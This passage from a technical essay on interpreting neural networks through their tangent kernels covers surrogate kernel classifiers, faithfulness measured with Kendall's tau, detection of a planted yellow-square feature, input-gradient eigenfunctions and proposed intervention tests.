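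The blog post also cites a 2022 result by Malladi and colleagues, in which the kernel at a language model's pretrained weights tracked how well the model did after fine-tuning on several tasks. This supports a more limited use of the kernel, as the initial kernel for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the ordinary linearisation applies if the weights move little.

### Kernel classifiers as stand-ins for the network

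Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested how closely a classifier built on the final kernel reproduces the network. Their surrogate computes the logit for class c as

g_c(x) = Σ_i A_ci κ(x, x_i) + b_c

The similarity κ sums the tangent kernels of the individual outputs and divides by the lengths of the gradients, so every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. A and b were fitted with cross-entropy on the network's training set, using the true labels. The surrogate therefore learns the same task as the network, rather than learning to reproduce the network's outputs.

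They measured faithfulness by comparing the probabilities that the network and its surrogate gave to the correct class, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of test inputs that both models rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, τ was 0.776, so the models ranked about 89% of pairs in the same order. Across eight combinations of network and data, τ ranged from 0.700 to 0.882, and the surrogate's accuracy was at most 2.2 percentage points below the network's.

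These values are hard to judge without a reference point. Engel and colleagues show that two unrelated but accurate models can reach a τ of 0.5 if their outputs cluster around 0 and 1. Two good classifiers also tend to be less confident on the same difficult images, which can raise τ. A natural reference would be the τ between two networks trained from different seeds.

The full kernel takes a lot of compute, so they also tried kernels that need less. The table compares them for ResNet-18 and for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Times are on an A100 GPU.

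| Kernel | τ, ResNet-18 | τ, BERT | Time, ResNet-18 | Time, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum over outputs | 0.776 | 0.81 | 389 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Same, with randomly projected gradients | 0.737 | 0.80 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| Outputs added first, then projected | 0.407 | 0.72 | 7.4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Activations from several layers | 0.768 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Activations entering the last layer | 0.630 | 0.52 | – | – |

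Random projection compresses each gradient to 10,240 numbers and loses little. Adding the outputs before taking the gradient loses much more on ResNet-18, perhaps because it discards any change that raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount. Leaving out the normalisation reduces τ to 0.658 for ResNet-18 and to about 0.5 for BERT.

This ranking changed when Engel and colleagues fitted the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the true labels. On ResNet-18, τ for the full kernel fell from 0.776 to 0.442, while τ for the kernel that adds the outputs first rose from 0.407 to 0.671, making it the best. The full kernel's drop is surprising, because a surrogate trained to copy the network should agree with it more. They suggest that using the same labels gives the surrogate and the network the same optimisation problem. Whatever the reason, τ depends on how the surrogate is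 fitted as well as on the kernel, so a high value does not directly measure how well the kernel describes the network.

They also planted a feature by putting a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelling those images as a single class, so that the trained network assigned this class to any image with the square. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the full kernel, 99.99% of flagged images had the square, and the method missed none. The kernel built from activations in several layers did almost as well, so this success does not require parameter gradients. The kernel from the last layer's activations failed, with only 1.65% of its flags correct.

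For ordinary images, no small set of training examples dominated the surrogate's decision, so Engel and colleagues warn that showing only the few training images with the largest contributions can mislead.

### From data points to input directions

None of these scores uses a derivative with respect to the input. As with the initial kernel, getting an input direction from an eigenvector requires taking the gradient of its eigenfunction φ at a particular input. Tsilivis and Kempe plotted these gradients for their features.

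Such a gradient is easy to see when the input is a single number. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) studies networks that estimate how the constituents of a proton share its momentum. The input is a fraction of the momentum, so the paper can plot each eigenvector as a curve with a visible slope. The leading eigenvectors aligned with the physically relevant directions during training. Eigenvectors over images can't be plotted this way. Lin's closest equivalent to such a plot is for the addition task. She started from a random input and changed it by gradient ascent to increase Σ_j u_j K_T(x, x_j). For an eigenvector combination corresponding to a wave of frequency k in b, the resulting input had k peaks in the half that encodes b.

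A surrogate that matches the network's outputs can still have different input gradients, as the dark pixel example showed earlier in this section. Engel and colleagues found signs of this when they trained small networks to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, built support vector machines (another type of kernel classifier) on the trained networks' kernels, and attacked both. The kernel classifiers were much more vulnerable than the networks, and their accuracy fell differently as the perturbations grew. The experiment measured only errors under attack, so these differences could come from the gradients, from how far the outputs were from the decision boundary, or from both.

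They used smooth hidden units for this test because they considered ReLU units impractical for an attack that requires second derivatives. But the kernel's slope requires differentiating the output once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input, and this mixed derivative is generally not zero in a ReLU network. For example, the slope in the two-pixel ReLU network was (0.2, 1.01). One could therefore repeat the comparison on standard networks, at least away from the region boundaries.

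The final kernel can identify the right direction without explaining where that direction came from. In the worked example, the top eigenfunction of the final kernel on the four images (±1, ±1) is proportional to w · x, and its gradient is parallel to the trained network's input gradient, (1, 1.272), so the hypothesis fully succeeds here. But most of the response to the second pixel existed before training, and the learned change was (1, 0.272). A network initialised at these final weights would fit the training image immediately and learn nothing, yet it would have the same kernel. Separating the learned part requires the initial weights, and assigning it to training examples requires the path the weights took during training.

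The eigenvalues also depend on how the network represents its function. Zhao notes that the kernel varies with the parameterisation as well as with the weights and the chosen data points. If we double w and halve v in the example, the function stays the same, but the ratio of the two eigenvalues rises from 2 to 17. A sharp drop in the eigenvalues can therefore reflect how scale is distributed between layers. Weight decay reduces this ambiguity by balancing the layers' scales.

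### Testing a claimed feature

Lin's evidence is correlational, so it does not establish that a network uses the features that its eigenvectors match. One possible intervention fails for an instructive reason. Each eigenvector defines a change in the weights,

d = Σ_j u_j ∇_θ f(x_j;θ_T)

and moving the weights by a small multiple εd changes the output at x by ελφ(x). The output therefore changes in exactly the pattern of the claimed feature. But this follows from the definition of the kernel and also holds for a network with random weights, so it is not evidence that the trained network uses the feature.

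One useful test is to remove or strengthen the feature while the network is running. In the transformer that adds numbers, one could subtract the waves of one key frequency from the activations. If the network uses them, accuracy should fall much further than after removing equally large components at other frequencies, and the part of the output that depends on the second key frequency should remain. In the language model, one could push the activations along a direction associated with nouns and measure whether this makes nouns more probable than an equally large push along a principal component does. When d contains only one layer's weights, it is a matrix of the same shape as the layer, and its leading singular vector on the input side is a candidate direction.

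For input directions, the test can be quantitative. An experimenter can make a small change to an image that alters the value of one leading eigenfunction but not the others, then compare the change in output that the kernel formula predicts with the network's actual response. Repeating this for many images and directions, including directions in which the data hardly vary, would test the input gradients themselves. Planted features such as the yellow square are a good place to start, because the experimenter can change them without altering the rest of the image.

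One can also intervene on the kernel during training. For the first 3,000 updates, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) added a penalty that pulled a network's kernel towards that of a teacher network. Across 40 pairs of runs, accuracy on held-out examples reached 50% after an average of 13,528 updates with the penalty and 20,200 without it. This is good evidence that early changes in the kernel affect later generalisation. But the penalty acted on the whole kernel, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of any one feature. One could test individual features by pulling the kernel towards one claimed feature at a time and checking whether only the behaviour that depends on that feature appears earlier.
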